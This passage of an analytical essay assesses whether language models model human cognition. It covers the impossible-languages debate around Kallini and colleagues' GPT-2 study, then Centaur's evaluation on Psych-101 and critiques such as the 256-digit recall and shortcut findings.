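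They are right about the random shuffle. Six words can appear in 720 orders, so shuffling can add up to log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits of unpredictability to a six-word sentence. That is about 1.6 bits per word, enough to triple the perplexity even for a perfect learner. Any learner would do worse on this language than on English, so the result can't distinguish a human-like learner from any other.

The deterministic shuffle is harder to judge. It loses no information, so a perfect learner who knew all the orders could predict the text as well as English. But a real learner has to discover a separate order for each sentence length, using only sentences of that length. Bowers and Mitchell say that slower learning here would be unsurprising under any theory. Partial reversal is a fairer comparison because it loses no information and adds only one rule, while still disrupting phrases that cross the marker.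 Kallini found a small gap for partial reversal, and Mitchell and Bowers found none.

Full reversal looks just as fair, but it keeps the words of each phrase together, so the result resembles a language like Japanese, in which verbs follow their objects. It does upset other regularities, such as the order of a pronoun and the name it refers to, but a person might still find the reversed language less impossible than it looks.

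Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose one program always predicts that the next digit in a string of zeros and ones will repeat the last, and another always predicts that it will change. Each program correctly predicts the final digit in four of the eight possible three-digit strings. An algorithm that does better than average on some problems must therefore do worse on others. Bowers and Mitchell infer that there was no need to show that language models learn some languages badly. Success on impossible languages, however, is informative because it falsifies a claim.

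The theorems guarantee that some problems are hard for GPT-2, but they don't identify which ones. GPT-2 could learn English and all twelve of Kallini's languages equally well without contradicting them. So the theorems don't make it a foregone conclusion that English would be the easiest of the set, which is what Kallini and colleagues reported. If the theorems apply, they also contradict the claim by Chomsky and his co-authors that such programs are "unlimited" in what they can learn, because no learner is. Bowers and Mitchell have a better argument, based on the complexity of the particular languages, that doesn't need a theorem.

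### Futrell and Mahowald's answer

Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe the study by saying it found only two impossible languages harder than English. According to Futrell and Mahowald, all the impossible variants were harder, and the study attributed this to biases that suit the structure of language, whether or not they are specific to language.

Kallini's results support them on the direction of the difference. The control did best in each family of languages, and the count of two omits the shuffles within stretches of five and ten tokens, which were also clearly harder than English. But Bowers and Mitchell wrote that models learned the other languages *almost* as easily as English, which agrees with Kallini's description of reversal and counting. So on these English experiments, the two sides mainly disagree about whether to stress that a gap exists or that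 it is small. Whether there is a consistent gap across languages is a factual question, and the 54 comparisons by Ziv and colleagues are evidence against one.

Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people would pass the test. They cite a brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues (2003), in which German speakers learned versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with impossible ones. One impossible rule formed questions by reversing the whole sentence, and another put the word for "not" after the third word. According to Futrell and Mahowald, participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language.

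Mitchell and Bowers had described the same study in 2020, and they too reported that participants mastered both kinds of rule. They added that people responded faster when using the natural rules. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, rose as people learned the natural rules but was negatively correlated with performance on the impossible ones. People may therefore have solved the impossible rules as puzzles, using abilities other than language. Mitchell and Bowers looked for a similar division in their LSTM but found that it used much the same connections for a sentence and its partly reversed version.

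The behavioural results favour Futrell and Mahowald, while the brain results favour Bowers. In an earlier experiment, Smith and colleagues (1993) taught an invented language to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Nobody mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence, which suggests a limit on what adults can learn, although Musso's participants coped with a similar rule for "not".

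All these people already had a first language, while Chomsky's claim is about children acquiring one. Nobody can ethically raise a child on partly reversed English, so the evidence that children couldn't learn it is indirect and comes mostly from the absence of such languages. A model's success with an impossible language therefore counts against the model only as far as we have reason to believe that children would fail, which is weaker than falsifying it. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), by Leivada and colleagues, goes further, arguing that linguists still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar.

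### Adequate or informative

Even if the two sides agreed about the gaps and about children, they would still be judging different claims. Bowers and Mitchell are testing whether language models are an *adequate* model of human language learning. A single language that models learn easily and children can't learn would refute that claim, no matter how many other languages are hard for the models.

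Futrell and Mahowald don't defend that claim. They say that current models don't share all human biases, and that a model can be informative without being limited to possible languages. Xu and colleagues agree, because a model without built-in grammar can show which human-like preferences arise from general learning. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes using the pattern of models' successes and failures on impossible languages to find out which biases help with language, rather than treating these languages as a pass-or-fail test. Futrell and Mahowald endorse this proposal.

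This is a reasonable way to use a model, but it makes the claim that models are "informative" very hard to refute, since almost any pattern would reveal something about biases. The narrower hypotheses that come out of such work can fail, and Hunter's comparison would be a good test of one. If GPT-2 learned the counting rule as easily as the phrase rule, Bowers and Mitchell would have a clearer example of a missing human bias than reversed sentences provide. If it strongly preferred the phrase rule, they would have to explain why a network with no built-in grammar shares the preference that Chomsky attributed to Universal Grammar.

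## The dispute over Centaur, a language model trained to predict human choices

Futrell and Mahowald want to learn about people from language models without claiming that the two work alike. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), who built Centaur, are more ambitious. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they say Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language", and describe it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

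Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. Its developers fine-tuned Llama by adding new parameters, amounting to 0.15% of the original number, and training only those on a collection of psychology experiments called Psych-101. The collection contains about 10.7 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, many of them about learning and decision making.

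The researchers rewrote each participant's session as a running text in the second person. In the text for a gardening experiment, for example, a tree with level 4 leafiness appears in the North garden, "you" press J to reject it and get 0 points, and then the next tree appears. During training, the researchers scored Centaur only on its predictions of what the participant pressed, so the rest of the text served as context.

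To score the model, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Before each choice, Centaur received everything that had happened so far, including the participant's own earlier choices, and gave a probability for each option. Each model's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for existing cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. Centaur therefore typically gave about 64% probability to the participant's choice, while the cognitive models gave about 57%.

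Bowers and others summarise the result as Centaur beating cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues wrote "all but one experiment", but their 14 comparison models covered most of the 160 experiments, not all, so there were fewer than 160 comparisons. A model wins a comparison by having the better average score, so it can win and still miss the effect that the experiment was about.

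The comparisons were also somewhat uneven. Each cognitive model was given one set of parameters for everybody, though psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the text. In two experiments where its makers had it predict each response in isolation, it only matched the cognitive models.

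### The case for Centaur

The easiest test Centaur passed was predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments. Binz and colleagues also tested it on experiments outside Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Altered task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
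| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The new cover story was for the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places and a second choice there may earn a reward. The version in Psych-101 uses spaceships, and the new one used magic carpets. The altered task offered three options, while a similar task in Psych-101 offers two. On the three-option task, the cognitive model did little better than guessing, which would score about 1.10, because its parameters came from the two-option task. Centaur had to generalize less, since Psych-101 also includes tasks with more than three options.

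The researchers then had Centaur do the tasks on its own, feeding its own choices back into it instead of a person's. They consider this a much stronger test than predicting the next choice. In a gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. In the two-step task, as with people, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had just been rewarded, and others mixed the two. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told The New York Times, in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, that Centaur was the first model able to do all these tasks "just like a human subject".

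Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory of decision making. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more accurate than others, had rated each product positively. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the choices, which was that people take the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

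They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these, people had taken the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a better expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture, in which each product gets the score

Σᵢ [σtᵢ + (1 − σ)]xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if expert i rated the product positively and 0 if not. The weights tᵢ are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, from the best expert to the worst, and σ sets how much the better experts count. Suppose experts 1 and 4 rate product A positively, while experts 2, 3 and 4 rate product B positively. The strict rule favours B, but the mixture favours A if σ is above 0.8. The mixture's misfit was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. Unlike Centaur, the mixture is a theory that a psychologist can read.

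### 256 digits and 1 millisecond

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praise Psych-101 as a resource for training and testing language models. They object that Centaur's makers did not test it severely and that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. They add that even a model without these faults might teach psychologists nothing, because predicting behavior successfully does not explain it.

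To test whether Centaur had human limits, the researchers changed the materials in two standard tasks. In a digit-span task, people hear or see a list of digits and repeat it in order, and they can usually manage about seven. Bowers reports in his comment on Error Statistics that Centaur could often recall 256 correctly. In a serial reaction time task, people respond to a sequence of signals as fast as they can. Centaur gave accurate responses with a reaction time of 1 millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for. No person could respond in 1 millisecond, because a signal from the eye takes tens of milliseconds to reach the visual part of the brain.

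The withheld data could not have revealed either result, because Binz and colleagues withheld new participants in the same conditions Centaur was trained on. Suppose the lists in a memory experiment never exceed 12 digits. One model has a memory limit like ours, while another can store everything but has learned from the transcripts to make mistakes once a list passes seven digits. Both would predict new participants equally well, so a good score can't distinguish them. A much longer list might, because the transcripts contain no human mistakes at that length for the second model to copy. The new cover story and the altered task don't help either, since neither required more than human ability.

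Bowers is less convincing when he says that all of Centaur's evaluation was of this kind. Centaur could have failed the simulations in which it played on its own, and many language models don't explore the options in the gambling task the way people do. But those simulations covered three kinds of task, while the claim about Centaur extended to any experiment that can be described in words.

### Whether the tests were too extreme

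*Nature* declined to publish the critique. According to Bowers, the editor said that Centaur's makers had acknowledged that it is not a theory, "nor should it be expected to replicate in extreme situations." *eLife* also rejected the critique, objecting that it depended on "one result that could change with training data/regime".

The first half of the *Nature* editor's reason is fair to Binz and colleagues, who say that turning Centaur into a unified theory is "the next step". But in it the editor mostly concedes the point about explanation and doesn't answer it.

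The second half is harder to defend. Psychologists wouldn't normally use a list as long as 256 digits, but digit span is one of the most common memory tests, and everyone knows that a person would fail to recall such a list. A model offered as a general account of cognition should fail too. The result would be more persuasive still with lists of 15 or 20 digits, which are well past most people's limit but aren't extreme.

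The reaction-time result is weaker evidence. Centaur makes no physical response and writes its reaction times as text, so asking it for a time of 1 millisecond mainly tests whether it will write an impossible number. The result also doesn't contradict what Binz and colleagues reported about timing. They used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to make it. A statistical model based on that uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% when it used the cognitive models' uncertainty.

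The *eLife* objection is true but beside the point. Another model might pass, as Bowers agrees, but the one in *Nature* did not.

Someone could drop the claim that Centaur models cognition and still use it to simulate participants. Its makers suggest using it to try out experiments in advance, for instance to find which design would produce the largest effect or how many people to recruit. A simulator doesn't have to explain anything, and Namazova and colleagues compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But because Centaur lacks a human memory limit, a psychologist who used it to choose list lengths for a memory experiment could get a useless answer. This flaw may matter less in simple gambling tasks, but the psychologist would need to check that against human data.

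*Not Even Wrong* (2025) extends the objection about explanation, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". The same method could fit data from any kind of behaviour, including non-human behaviour, so its success reveals little about what is special to human minds. In the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers says that Centaur's internal processes differ too much from ours to inform us about human cognition.

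The experiment with the four experts is a partial answer. The researchers used Centaur to find choices that their rule had failed to predict, and this led them to a better rule. Centaur only had to predict well for this, so a model that thinks very differently from people can still help psychologists work towards an explanation. The demonstration is limited because Centaur had already been trained on data from other participants in the same experiment. It would be more impressive with a task that was new to the model.

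### What other researchers found

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed information that Centaur should have needed from the four tasks on which it had done best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another, they replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J. In the most extreme condition, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

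Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of them when it was given only the key presses. In an earlier study, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu also found that Centaur kept much of its lead after they removed crucial information from the instructions.

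Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers, and does not truly understand instructions. The key-press result is good evidence for the first claim. If a model can beat a cognitive model without any information about the options or rewards, then beating cognitive models is not a severe test of whether a model decides as people do.

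The order to answer J is poorer evidence about understanding. Centaur's job was to predict a person, and the text showed that person pressing other keys. A predictor that understood the order perfectly should soon have noticed that the participant was ignoring it. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding took away. They don't reject the general approach, and they call Centaur a valuable tool. Its makers did not respond to questions about the study from Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

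Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could produce human-like behaviour without a person's choices to guide it. They explain why good prediction doesn't guarantee this. A person might choose the left slot machine 55 times and then, after the better machine has changed, choose the right one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch machines if it played on its own.

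Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a task where the better of two machines changed after 50 trials, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never adapted. The original Llama predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning program instead of people, though people do switch in such tasks.

The second task was the gambling task in which Centaur had earned about as much as people. Players get either one free choice or six, and people explore more when they have six because they have time to use what they learn. The task was designed to measure this effect, and Centaur did not show it. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in the same task, but they had looked at total earnings and an estimate of how much players valued information. Namazova's group looked at how often players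 picked the better machine, so both findings can be right.

In a third task, which was not in Psych-101, players had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur made many more errors than people did, and it predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model. This supports Bowers's complaint that a good score can hide missing psychological effects. But it complicates the picture of Centaur as superhuman, because here it was less capable than the people it was supposed to imitate.

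Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether Centaur's special training was needed. They gave five general language models a file of information about the two-step task and had them predict one set of human choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 (lower is better), slightly worse than Centaur's 0.51 but better than the cognitive model's 0.61.

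They warn that the scores are not strictly comparable, because they estimated each probability by sampling 150 answers, while Binz and colleagues read it directly from the model. Their own control experiment raises a bigger doubt. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the file, two of the models did much worse. Their scores, where lower is better, rose from about 0.54 and 0.55 to 0.67 and 0.69, and tossing a coin would score 0.69. People have to choose before they see the reward, so the result does little to show that an ordinary language model could match Centaur in a fair test.

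Their analysis of Centaur's design is more useful to Bowers. They note that people can hold only three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has access to the whole session and none of it fades. They also cite evidence that people plan less in the two-step task when their memory is occupied with something else. A good test of Centaur would therefore be whether it also plans less under the same distraction. But Da Pelo and colleagues fully credit Centaur with human-like errors, because its simulated players showed the same range of planning and habit as real ones.

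### Making language models less superhuman

Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, share Bowers's worry about memory but want to repair language models and keep using them. They study reading and, as Houghton and colleagues recommended, use models to measure how predictable each word is, which they then use to predict how long readers will spend on it. Until about 2022, models that were better at guessing the next word also predicted reading times better. Among newer and larger models, those that are better at guessing the next word predict reading times worse.

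Oh and Linzen think that the newer models store too many facts and retain too much of the text they process. A reader who has never learned where Elvis Presley was born will not expect the word "Tupelo", but a large model will predict it. One analysis of reading times found that models predicted proper names much better than people did, and that the gap was wider for larger models. When a passage repeats, models can predict the second copy almost perfectly, while readers speed up much less than they would with perfect memory.

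This evidence is mostly correlational, as they acknowledge, because much of it comes from people reading ordinary newspaper articles and stories. Some experiments on the models support the same conclusion. Making a model give more weight to recent words, or giving it only the last few, has usually brought its predictions closer to human reading times, though one study had a contrary result.

To limit long-term memory, they suggest training on less text, or deleting facts that most readers don't know. They would also change the training goal so that a model gets some credit for predicting any plausible city after "Elvis Presley was born in", not only the right one. To limit short-term memory, they suggest making earlier phrases fade or letting similar words interfere with each other. Another option is to return to recurrent networks such as the LSTM, whose summary of earlier words has a fixed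 size.

Bowers asks for much of this. Oh and Linzen propose new experiments in which people read stories that require them to remember a list. The researchers would vary the list's length and the amount of text before the list matters again. This is the digit-span test in a more natural setting. Their account of the trend also gives less reason to expect that a later model will fix the problem by itself, since ordinary improvements in predicting words have been making models fit human readers less well.

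Unlike Bowers, they start from a model's usefulness as a measure of predictability. If researchers adjust the amount of forgetting until the model matches reading times, they will have a better measure but not a severe test of how people forget. A severe test would require them to fix the model's memory limit first and then predict the results of a new experiment. For example, if similar words interfere with each other in the model, both the model and human readers should have more trouble with a list of similar names than with an equally long list of dissimilar ones. A correct prediction would support a particular explanation of forgetting, the kind of result that Bowers finds missing from Centaur.
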